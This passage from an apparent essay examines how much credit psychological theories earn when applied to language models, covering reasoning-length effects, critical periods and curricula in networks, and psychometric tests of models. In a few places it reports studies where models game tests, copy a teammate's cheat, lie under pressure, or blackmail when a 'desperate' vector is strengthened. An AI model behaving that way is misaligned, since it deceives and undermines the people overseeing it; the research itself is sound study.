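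Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found both halves of the curve on one test, which asks what the characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. Asking DeepSeek-V3, a model without built-in reasoning, to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3%. Raising o3's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest cut its accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%. Whether the prediction "thinking will hurt" is right on this test depends on the model and the setting, so a theorist now has to specify both.

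Reasoning still helps on average, even on questions designed to trick models. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found that extended thinking raised the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about three points on 100 brainteasers. It lowered GPT-5.4's score by 27 points on questions about everyday physics, but there were only five of those.

These findings raise the baseline for any new forecast. In 2024 it was fairly surprising that reasoning could make a good model much worse. Today an informed forecaster would expect this on some tasks and at some lengths, so a psychological theory earns credit only if it predicts those tasks and lengths more accurately than that forecaster can. The higher baseline doesn't reduce the credit due to the 2024 forecast, though newer theories might explain the same drops better.

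There are several such rival explanations, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares two of them. One attributes the decline to errors that build up at each step, faster when the steps are hard, and the other to a limit on how much a model can attend to. They make different predictions, and neither relies on human psychology.

A third rival comes closest to the face task. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, asked models about pictures, for example which of two shapes was in front. Once an open model had written an answer in its reasoning, it relied mostly on that sentence rather than the picture. When Zhang kept the text and swapped in a picture with the opposite arrangement, the models' answers changed by only 2 to 9 points. Without written reasoning, the same swap changed them by up to 77 points. So reasoning hurts when the sentence a model writes is less accurate than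 the answer it would have given without reasoning.

Zhang used this idea to estimate how much reasoning would change accuracy on new photographs, with an average error of 1.3 points. How impressive that is depends on the baseline. For the seven smaller models in the study, the changes on these questions ranged from zero to a loss of 5.6 points. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 3.7 points. Always predicting a loss of four points would have given an average error of only 1.4, though choosing four would have taken some luck or hindsight. Using Zhang's rule also requires measuring how accurate the model's sentences are, so someone has to collect the reasoning first.

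Zhang compares the effect to the human difficulty with faces, and both accounts may be right about the open models. But reasoning did not hurt the six leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three of them went back to the picture after writing. A defender of the human analogy could reasonably say that these models no longer share the human limit, but that explanation would earn credit only if the defender could tell in advance which models still have it.

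### The price of adjustable parts

The condition about shared limits can make the theory fit any result, because researchers can say that models share the human limit on tasks where they get worse and lack it on tasks where they don't. Suppose the researchers had sorted the six tasks only after seeing the results, and could as easily have put each task in either group. Before the sorting, the theory's probability of a drop on each task was 50%, the average of 80% and 20%. The theory therefore earns 1.9 bits, as in the third row of the table, instead of the six bits it would have earned if the researchers had sorted the tasks first.

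Statisticians have a general name for this danger. Measurements always contain some noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise along with the real pattern. This is *overfitting*, and it makes the theory worse at predicting new data. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that it is one of the main reasons to distrust accommodation. They relied on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in this form:

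score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the theory) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parts. The logarithm is natural, so a difference of 1 equals about 1.44 bits. The score estimates how well the theory will predict new data of the same kind.

Suppose a theory with six adjustable parts fits some data with a log probability of −8, and a theory with two fits them with −11. The first theory makes the data about 20 times more probable. But after a penalty of one point per adjustable part, it scores −14 and the second scores −13, so the simpler theory should predict slightly better.

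Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers after seeing all of it. If you can calculate both theories' Akaike scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted and Annie didn't, because the scores already penalize adjustable parameters. If you can't, Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit.

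People judging a borrowed theory usually can't count its adjustable parts, such as those in the word "repression" or in the decision that a model shares a human limit. Akaike's formula is also reliable only when there are many more observations than adjustable parts, so it wouldn't help with six tasks and six yes-or-no decisions. It is usually better to hold some data back, as Mukherjee and colleagues did when they forecast each model's behavior from that of the other four. Overfitting then shows up as bad forecasts, without anyone having to count adjustable parts.

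### What a score cannot settle

Most borrowed theories provide no probabilities, so someone has to supply them. In the six-task example, suppose the theory sorts the tasks correctly, but one reader takes it to imply 60% confidence in each verdict and another 95%. With the baseline at 20%, the first reader would give the theory 3.5 bits and the second 7.5. Both readings are consistent with the theory, which doesn't specify a number. The best remedy is to ask several of its supporters for probabilities before the test and score each of them. If their probabilities differ widely, the score depends more on the forecaster than on the theory.

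Adding up bits also assumes that earlier results don't help a forecaster predict later ones. The three tasks that showed drops may share a cause, such as the difficulty of putting certain patterns into words. A baseline forecaster who had seen models fail on the grammar task might raise their estimate of the chance of a drop on each of the next two from 20% to 50%. The three hits would then earn 3.4 bits instead of 6. If the tests can be run one after another, both forecasters should update their probabilities after each result.

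Disagreements about the baseline can be impossible to resolve. Liu and colleagues' six tasks aren't a sample from any agreed list, and two careful people could give a large drop on the grammar task a 10% or a 40% chance. If the probability under the theory is 80%, a large drop earns the theory three bits with the first baseline and one bit with the second, so they disagree only about how much it gains. If one of them had set the baseline at 85%, they would disagree about whether the theory had gained anything, and only a new prediction on which their probabilities differ could help resolve the dispute.

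## When a prediction fails: developmental theories in machine learning

A failed prediction lowers a theory's score, but it doesn't tell you which idea was wrong. Every prediction about a model combines the theory with bridging assumptions and with the assumption that the test worked. After a failure, you have three choices:

1. Reject the theory.
2. Keep the theory and blame a bridging assumption or the test.
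3. Keep the theory but limit its scope, for example to vision.

The second choice sometimes works. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where an unknown one had to be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot on their first night of looking. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

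Researchers have spent years testing two ideas about child development on neural networks, and both have failed some tests. One is that early experience has effects that later experience can't undo. The other is that learners do better if they start with simple material.

### When to defend a theory

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists work within research programs. Each program has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of assumptions that they change when predictions fail. In Newtonian astronomy, Newton's laws were part of the core and the list of known planets was part of the belt. Lakatos accepted this protection of the core. He called a program *progressive* if the changes to its belt lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if the changes only explain failures away.

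In 1973 Elie Zahar, who also proposed the idea of problem novelty, distinguished three ways in which a change to a theory can be ad hoc:

- The changed theory makes no new predictions.
- It makes new predictions, but none has come true, either because nobody has tested them or because they failed.
- The change doesn't fit the program's general approach, even if its predictions come true.

The Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc in any of these ways, while the Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc in the second. The persona account's reply that a model's mistakes may be a character's mistakes comes close to being ad hoc in the first way. A theory that explains children's behavior entirely by experience would be ad hoc in the third way if its supporters dealt with a failure by adding an inborn instinct. The new version may predict well, but only because it uses a rival theory's idea.

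Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, argued in 1990 that this kind of defense is justified only if the theory's risky predictions have come true before. A theory with such successes, which Meehl called "money in the bank", probably contains some truth, so it makes sense to look for the fault elsewhere. Without them, a failure should count against the theory itself.

Meehl gave the example of a weather theory that predicts April will be wetter than May. Being right would give the theory little support, because anyone has about an even chance of guessing correctly. If the theory instead names the seven days in April on which it will rain, and it rains on six of them and one other day, the prediction has, strictly speaking, failed. But someone guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 tries, so it would be foolish to discard the theory.

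Meehl's rule disadvantages new theories, which have had no time to build a track record, and Lakatos wanted to treat young research programs leniently. A reasonable compromise is that supporters may keep working on an unproven theory, but others have no reason to believe it yet.

If a theory is borrowed from child psychology and a network doesn't learn as children do, psychologists can keep the theory for children and conclude that networks are different, but the theory then no longer applies to networks at all. Its good record with children can therefore support a claim about networks only for a while, after which the claim needs successful predictions about networks.

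### Blurred images

A *critical period* is a stretch of early development in which missing or distorted experience does damage that later experience can't repair. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that kittens with one eye closed early in life never gained normal sight in that eye. Children whose cataracts go untreated for too long can have a similar problem.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated a cataract in a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. For the first part of training, they removed the fine detail from each image by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs (full passes through the training images), as many as a control network received.

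If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much worse, making up to three times as many errors. The researchers also blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. This did the most harm about 30 epochs in, and little or none later.

Two further results resembled findings in people and animals. Turning the images upside down early in training did no lasting harm, and adults can similarly adapt to goggles that invert their view. Replacing the images with random noise early in training did less harm than blurring them. Animals kept in darkness early in life can also suffer less than animals with distorted vision, because darkness seems to prolong the critical period.

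These results give some support to the idea of critical periods. Nobody developed the idea to fit networks, and without it the results would probably have seemed unlikely, because engineers often train a network on one set of images before another and usually find that the earlier training helps. But Achille and colleagues published no prediction beforehand, and they could choose which animal findings to compare with their results.

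Developmental psychology could also have explained the opposite result. Newborns see poorly, and some researchers think this helps them by making them learn to recognize whole faces before details. In 2018 Vogelsang and colleagues reported that early blur helped a face-recognition network. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) used the same network and images with a method they considered more suitable, and found no advantage. Months of blur could help children while years of it hurt them, so both theories could be true. But until someone specifies how many training epochs correspond to a month, the two theories together can explain either result in a network, so they don't predict which one will occur.

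### Brain chemistry or learning

The usual explanation of critical periods in animals is that chemical changes in the maturing brain make its connections harder to alter. Artificial neural networks have no such chemistry, so something else must produce the effect in them.

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for these periods in nearly the simplest kind of network with several layers. Each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers, so researchers can write down equations for how the network learns. In one experiment, the network had two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and the researchers temporarily blocked one of them. When they blocked it early, the open pathway learned everything and the blocked one never caught up, but blocking it late made no difference. When they also prevented the open pathway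 from learning one feature, the blocked pathway later learned only that feature. A 1972 experiment on animals had found the same kind of competition between eyes.

In a second experiment, a network had to fill in a table of 10,000 numbers from 2,000 known ones. The table was a mixture of five underlying patterns. Networks that had first practiced on a table with ten patterns did worse, and more so if they had more layers. In a network with D layers, the strength σ of a pattern grows at this rate:

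growth of σ = D × σ^(2 − 2/D) × (how much strengthening the pattern would reduce the error)

With one layer, the exponent is zero, so a pattern's current strength has no effect on its growth. With three layers, the exponent is 4/3, so if one pattern is ten times as strong as another, it grows about 22 times as fast for the same reduction in error. Early advantages therefore tend to last. One-layer networks showed no critical period, as this account would suggest. The harm also disappeared when the researchers supplied 3,000 or 4,000 known numbers, because the network then had enough information to correct its first patterns.

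The theory of critical periods claims that a pattern of behavior exists and that brain chemistry causes it. The network experiments supported the first claim but not the second. The account based on learning also explains why the number of layers and the amount of data matter, which a theory of brain chemistry doesn't address. Chemistry may still be the main cause in animals, where experimenters can use drugs to start the critical period early.

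Learning theory has also produced at least one small forecast. In an online dialogue, kave and Baker discussed singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks settle on solutions. Baker had worked out from it that the critical period might end later if the network trained on smaller batches of images, but thought common sense implied the opposite. kave bet ten dollars on the theory and won. Accuracy fell to about 77% when the blur lasted 80 to 100 epochs with batches of 128 images, and 120 to 160 epochs with batches of 64. They judged this by eye from two graphs, and a win at even odds provides at most one bit of evidence.

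### Reopening the window

Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of additional training could overcome the early damage. That claim now looks too strong. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and got the same effect. In both studies, the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the network's weights, shrank by 3% per epoch, to 16% of its starting value after 60 epochs and 5% after 100. When Pawlak reset it to its starting value at the end of the blur, most of the damage disappeared.

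So the researchers had partly built the network's aging into its training schedule. Achille and colleagues had considered this possibility and still found a critical period with a constant learning rate. But that rate was a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, and Pawlak's results suggest that a low rate can itself keep a network from recovering. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because Kleinman and colleagues also found critical periods with constant rates.

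A defender can narrow the claim to say that early blur does lasting harm unless something restores the network's ability to change. The narrower claim fits Pawlak's result but predicts nothing new. Biology could have suggested this claim in advance, since neuroscientists had already restored some plasticity in adult rats by keeping them in the dark, but Pawlak got the idea from machine-learning research.

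The explanation based on learning has led to more new predictions. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small language models on ordinary text and held back passages full of repetition, from which models learn to continue a sequence they have seen before. The longer Dong waited to supply these passages, the longer the models took to learn the skill, and when the delay was long enough, they never learned it. Their overall performance kept improving throughout, so the problem did not show up in the usual measures. Resetting only the weights that determine where a model directs its attention restored the ability to learn the skill in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what information it passes on restored it in none of six.

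Dong preregistered these tests and fixed the theory's constants in advance. The theory is also borrowed, but from the physics of how crystals begin to form, so its success is evidence that networks can have critical periods, but not that child psychology explains them.

### Second languages

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less fluent than those who start early. Adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language completely, whereas young children can lose theirs. Some researchers attribute both effects to the maturing brain. Others think learning the first language is enough to make the brain less flexible. If they are right, language models should show both effects too.

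A loose enough definition can make this prediction come true automatically. In *Perception Point*, Saraswat, Bhatia and colleagues (2021) trained networks to read lips and identified the critical period as the time when accuracy rises suddenly, but almost anything that learns has a stretch of fast improvement. In a better test, networks that switched to a second language only after fully learning the first were 6% to 13% less accurate in it than networks that switched earlier, as the human pattern would suggest.

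The most thorough test on text had the opposite result. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of small model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on English and either German or Finnish. Some models learned both languages together and others learned one after the other, with the same amount of text in each language. To test for forgetting, they also trained models on English first. The table compares the results with the human pattern.

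| | People | Ordinary models | Models with an added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language started late | Less fluent than with an early start | As good as or better than with an early start | Much worse |
| First language no longer used after long exposure | Mostly kept | Almost completely forgotten | Partly kept |

Training for eight times as long did not make the first language any more secure. To get the human pattern, Constantinescu and colleagues had to add a penalty when the second language began:

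total error = error on the second language + λ × (changes to weights that matter for the first language)

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. A high value preserves the first language but almost prevents the model from learning the second, while a low value lets the model learn the second but lose most of the first. After trying a range of values, the researchers chose 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa because these left each model about equally good at both languages.

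By Zahar's first test, the penalty is close to ad hoc. A term that penalizes changes to the first language will obviously protect that language and hinder the next one, and the researchers set its strength by looking at the outcome. Two results were less obvious. With longer training, the penalty limited how well the models learned English rather than just slowing them down, much as many adult learners stop improving before they sound native. The models with the penalty also seemed to learn English grammar better if their first language was related to English, which was not clearly true of the models without it. Nobody had predicted either result from the penalty, so the penalty doesn't pass Zahar's second test yet. It could pass if someone set λ using one pair of languages and correctly predicted the ceiling for another pair.

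The result of the third test depends on which theory you hold. The penalty imposes a loss of flexibility from outside, which is what you would add if you think the brain matures on a schedule. But adding it means giving up your central idea if you think learning itself closes the window. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that their results refute the strong claim that successful learning always produces critical periods, but are only weak evidence that people have an inborn critical period.

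Supporters of the learning explanation can still attribute the failure to the test. The researchers restarted the learning rate when the second language began, as engineers normally do, and the same step undid most of the damage in Pawlak's experiment. The explanation's success with blurred images makes this defense somewhat reasonable, though less so in language than in vision. The defense can also be tested, because if the restart hid the effect, models trained without it should learn English worse the later they start, and should forget less of their first language.

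The prediction also failed for speech. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained models on recordings of parents talking to small children in Japanese, French or English. Models that started English later tended to tell English sounds apart better. Models trained longest on English as a first language lost the most of this ability when they switched to another language.

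### A smaller claim that predicted more

Limiting a theory's scope can show researchers where to look, though it is often a retreat. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) proposed that early experience lasts only in the lowest levels of processing, such as the analysis of raw sound, because everything learned later depends on those levels. They started from research on children adopted abroad, who can't remember their birth language but relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. This advantage doesn't seem to extend to grammar.

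The researchers trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them completely to another. After 4,000 training steps in French, a model that had started with German scored 25.9% on German, about the same as when the sound was scrambled. It eventually became as good at French as a model that had learned only French. But when the researchers taught it German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than the French-only model and 13% fewer than a model that had started with English. When they swapped layers between the models, swapping the lowest layers reduced this advantage the most, so the trace of German was mainly in those layers.

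This repair passes all three of Zahar's tests. It made a new prediction about where the trace would be, the prediction came true, and the explanation still relies on learning. It deserves moderate credit because Plantinga and colleagues didn't register their prediction, and faster relearning was expected. Hermann Ebbinghaus had described it in people in 1885, and others had found it in image networks. The location of the trace was less predictable, although an engineer might have guessed it because early layers are often useful for more than one task.

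The smaller claim also provides a way to recheck the speech models that showed no critical period. Koga and colleagues measured only the ninth layer, where Plantinga's account predicts little or no trace of early experience. If the account is right, the lower layers of the same models should show a stronger trace.

But the original prediction about second languages still fails, because the adopted models had no lasting trouble with French. The results are consistent with the claim that early learning leaves hidden traces, but not with the claim that the opportunity to learn a second language is lost.

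### Starting small

The second developmental idea succeeded at first. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from a made-up language similar to English. In some sentences, such as "boys who chase the dog see girls", the verb "see" has to agree with "boys" and not with the nearer "dog". The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full language when he limited its memory to three or four words at first and extended it step by step. This fit a proposal by the psychologist Elissa Newport that children learn languages well partly because they can't take in much at a time.

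In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported nearly the opposite. Their networks learned a similar language better when they saw all of it from the start, and the advantage grew when the sentences were more realistic, with restrictions on which nouns could go with which verbs. They suggested that Elman's network had failed on the full language largely because its initial weights were too close to zero. They also noted that networks tend to learn simple, short-range patterns first even when no one orders the training sentences by difficulty. On this account, learning still goes from simple to complex, but the learner doesn't need limits or simplified input.

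Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived ordered training in 2009 under the name *curriculum learning*. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize regular shapes such as circles and squares before more varied ones. In another, a language model started with the 5,000 most common words and gradually worked up to 20,000. Both did better than with unordered training. Bengio's explanation came from mathematics, where solving a smoothed version of a problem first can provide a good starting point for solving the real one. This explanation led to new predictions, some of which came true, but they no longer depended on anything about children.

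The BabyLM competitions, which began in 2023, tested the developmental version more fairly. Entrants had to train language models on no more than 100 million words, and children hear fewer than that by the age of 13. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report that many teams in the first competition tried curricula, which were "largely unsuccessful", with modest gains in some cases. One team compared several curricula systematically and found few improvements over ordinary training, while the winning models had a better architecture.

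The same thing happened in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, but the most effective entries changed the architecture or the training method. A new track tested another idea from child development by letting models learn from a larger model's feedback, somewhat as children learn from adults. This did only a little better than curriculum learning. Some entries beat the organizers' baseline, but scores were generally higher in a track that used only text.

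A competition is an imperfect test, because a curriculum could help a weak model that still loses to a stronger one. Entrants also chose how to order the text, so a defender of the theory can always say that they chose badly. But after three competitions that excuse is becoming less convincing, since nobody has used the theory to pick the right order in advance.

Elman's other method, limiting memory at first, may have lasted better. The organizers of the 2025 competition trained their main baseline on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60% of its training steps, then on 256 and finally on 512. Short passages also take less compute to process, so engineers' use of them is not evidence that Elman was right. Testing that would require comparing this schedule with one that uses long passages throughout and the same total compute.

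By Meehl's standard, starting small now has a weak record of successful predictions. Its most striking success may have depended on a poor choice of initial weights, and revisions have mostly narrowed the claim or replaced its psychology with mathematics. New successes could still strengthen that record. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers for the 2026 competition, announced a track in which models learn from several languages. A supporter could use the theory to rank languages by how much a simple-to-complex training order should help, and publish the ranking before anyone trains the models.

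## What the earned credit covers

A successful prediction usually depends on only part of a theory, but people who hear about the success tend to credit the whole theory.

John Worrall handles this by dividing a theory into a core and its free parameters. In his example of sodium light, the core is the claim that light is a wave, and the wavelength is a free parameter. The bands used to set the wavelength don't support the core, which is compatible with many other wavelengths.

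A finding supports the core directly if it follows from the core without any such adjustment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Worrall's example of planets that sometimes seem to move backward across the sky. The backward motion follows naturally from Copernicus's core idea, because the Earth moves too and periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the center, could fit this only by adding smaller circles, called epicycles, and adjusting them.

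In the superego account of emergent misalignment, the strength of the model's superego can be chosen to fit the model's behavior, so the misbehavior supports the account only if there is other evidence that the model had a superego.

### Deleting one part at a time

To find out which parts of a theory a prediction needed, delete them one at a time and try to derive the prediction again. Take Vaid's prediction that agents would copy a cheat more often if the record marked it as accepted. A full theory of social norms might make three claims:

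- **Example:** seeing others do something makes an agent more likely to do it.
- **Approval:** learning that the group accepts something makes an agent more likely to do it.
- **Belonging:** agents respond to approval because they want to belong to the group.

The prediction still follows from the claim about approval if you drop either the claim about example or the claim about belonging. If you drop the claim about approval, nothing explains why an accepted cheat should spread more than a rejected one. The successful prediction therefore supports the claim about approval and is no evidence for or against the other two. Lin makes a similar point about prompts such as "Everyone agrees with X", which can change a model's answer without engaging anything like a person's need to belong.

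Another test is to replace each part of the theory with a weaker claim and check whether the prediction still follows. Here it does if agents take acceptance as information about what counts as finishing the job. Until another experiment distinguishes this from the claim about group approval, the credit covers only what the two claims have in common.

This is easy to miss because evidence for one claim can make the whole theory more probable without supporting the other claim. Suppose the claim about approval has a 20% chance of being true, the claim about belonging has a 50% chance, and the two are independent. The chance that both are true is then 10%. A result that is four times as likely if approval matters as if it doesn't raises the probability of the approval claim to 50% and the chance that both are true to 25%. The probability of the belonging claim is still 50%.

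### Behavior, trait and mechanism

Even the part of a theory that earned the credit can mean several things when someone applies it to a model. The table separates three claims that people often treat as one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The behavior will recur | The same result in repeated runs, with reworded prompts and different settings |
| The model has the trait the theory names | Different measures of the trait that agree with each other and with what the model does |
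| The model works by the mechanism the theory describes | Changes to the internal process that change the behavior as the theory predicts |

One successful prediction may support only the claim about recurrence, because in Lin's framework stronger claims need all the evidence that weaker ones need, and more. The framework has a more demanding level for claims that a model's processes reveal how human minds work. It draws on two traditions, one about what a score means and the other about whether an experiment shows cause and effect.

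Recurrence limits how well a score can predict anything else, because the correlation between a test and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If a questionnaire's scores correlate at only 0.40 when a model takes it twice, their correlation with the model's conduct can't be higher than about 0.63.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the evidence that a score reflects the trait it is named after. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined attempts to extract general capabilities from models' benchmark scores with the statistics that psychologists use for human abilities. The main "capability" was often a proxy for model size. Such a score could predict results on new tests quite well, even if it were named after the wrong trait.

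What a score predicts also matters. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that four older models from OpenAI and Meta generally met the standard criteria for validity, including predictive validity. The questionnaire asked about product recommendations on Amazon, and answers about usefulness and ease of use predicted other answers about intending to buy. The models were never asked to buy anything. Each prompt also included the earlier answers, so the model may only have been staying consistent with them.

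### Whether models do what they say they do

Several studies have checked questionnaire answers against conduct. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, then tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would suggest, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of all its links running in the expected direction. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but hardly changed their sycophancy.

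Personality questionnaires only weakly predict single acts in people too, so a weak link is not surprising. The directions are a bigger problem for a borrowed theory, because its predictions would depend on them.

One possible excuse is that human traits are the wrong categories for models. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered very consistently, and their answers fell into five traits. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, the average correlation between their ratings and the models' self-ratings was 0.09. The raters agreed with each other most about how guarded a model was, and on that trait the correlation was −0.14. It reached 0.40 for wordiness, which is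 about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 25 models.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its test scenarios from the questionnaire statements so that the questions and the behavior tested would match more closely, but the models' answers still predicted their behavior poorly.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, added the baseline that such studies usually lack. They ran nine tests of behavior, including sycophancy and lying under pressure, and asked models to forecast how often they would show the behavior in each situation. The table shows how well several kinds of forecast matched the measured rates.

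| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model is asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model is asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and the larger models showed no more knowledge specific to themselves than the smaller ones did. So even an accurate self-description may reflect only general knowledge of how AI assistants tend to behave.

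*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that, with a fine-grained questionnaire, models' answers matched their behavior about as well as people's intentions match their actions when the answers and behavior came from the same session. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but hardly changed on tests of implicit bias and honesty. Agreement within a session is weak evidence of a trait, because the model can read its earlier answers. The links that persisted across sessions are better evidence, and a theory that had predicted them would deserve credit.

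For now, a model's high score on an anxiety questionnaire, like those of the models questioned as therapy clients, is a poor predictor of what it will do. Models may still have stable traits, and other measures may work better. Lin describes one that scored a model's reactions to 5,000 neutral words. The scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model wrote, but this was an easy prediction because both measure the tone of words.

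*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) suggests why there is a gap between models' self-reports and their behavior. In four models, the internal directions that changed self-reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed behavior. If the two depend on different internal processes, training could easily change one without the other.

### Emotion inside a model

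Evidence about mechanism requires looking inside the model and changing something there. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They called the resulting direction in the model's activity an emotion vector.

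They then listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose one from every pair, presented in both orders. From the 4,032 choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. When the model read about an activity, the strength of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and the strength of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

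Those correlations alone don't show that the vectors affect the choices, so the researchers took half of the activities and added an emotion vector while the model read about them. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had chosen an activity half the time against some alternative would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the original correlations closely predicted the size of these shifts (r = 0.85).

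This is good evidence that something in the vectors influences the model's choices. The deletion check removes emotions from the theory and keeps only the claim that the model represents how good or bad things are and prefers the good ones. This simpler theory also predicts that "blissful" will raise scores and "hostile" will lower them. Consistent with it, the main dimension along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant emotions are. To support the claim that particular emotions matter, researchers could add vectors for equally unpleasant emotions, such as sadness and desperation, and check whether their effects differ in the way a theory of emotion predicts.

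The choices were also only stated preferences, which may not match behavior. But Sofroniew and colleagues tested behavior too, and found that strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a task in test scenarios, while strengthening "calm" made it less likely.

Other parts of the human theory did less well. A person who gets terrible news usually stays sad for a while, even when reading something cheerful. The vectors instead tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next stretch of text, whether it was the Assistant's, the user's or a fictional character's. The researchers looked for a signal of a lasting emotional state and found none that was convincing, though the model could store such a state in a form they missed. They conclude that emotion concepts influence the model's behavior, but they don't claim that it feels anything.

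### From success to truth

Repeated successful predictions might seem to justify believing in a theory's mechanism without this kind of work. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Later defenders of the argument count only novel successes, because anyone can fit a false theory to known facts.

The usual reply is that false theories have made novel predictions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ptolemy's astronomy among them, along with assumptions behind the discovery of Neptune. Le Verrier calculated that Neptune was about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. The true figure is 30, but he still got the planet's direction right to within a degree.

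Some defenders answer that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. They argue that although the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, was false, the parts behind its successes survived in later physics. Identifying the right parts takes care. Le Verrier had to assume a distance for Neptune to do his calculation. Deleting that distance would have made the prediction impossible, so his false figure would have earned credit under the deletion check. Replacing it with a looser claim, that the planet was somewhere beyond Uranus at a broadly similar distance, would have given a fairer result. The encyclopedia attributes a more cautious view to Leconte, that success shows that some part of a theory is true without showing which.

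Successful predictions are even weaker evidence that a psychological theory is true when they are about language models, because a false theory can succeed there in a known way. If a model imitates what its training text reports about people, ten predictions from the same textbook could all come true for that reason. More successes of the same kind would not help settle whether the theory is true. That would require testing predictions in cases where imitation and the theory would lead to different results, or running experiments on the model's internals.

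### When a new model arrives

Credit earned on one model may not carry over to the next. Lin points out that evidence of reliability expires with each new version, because an update can change how a model responds to the same prompts.

How much carries over depends on the behavior. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behavior of other models closely predicted which situations would lead a model to game its tests (r = 0.89), but it did not predict results on one test of whether agents follow policies (r = −0.09). These correlations measure which situations make a behavior more common, and the overall rate can still differ greatly between models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheat in Vaid's experiments, while other models did so most of the time.

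If you know nothing else about how widely an effect holds, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough starting point. After an effect has appeared in all n models tested, its chance of appearing in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 67% after one model and 86% after five. Five versions from one developer should count for less than five models from different developers.

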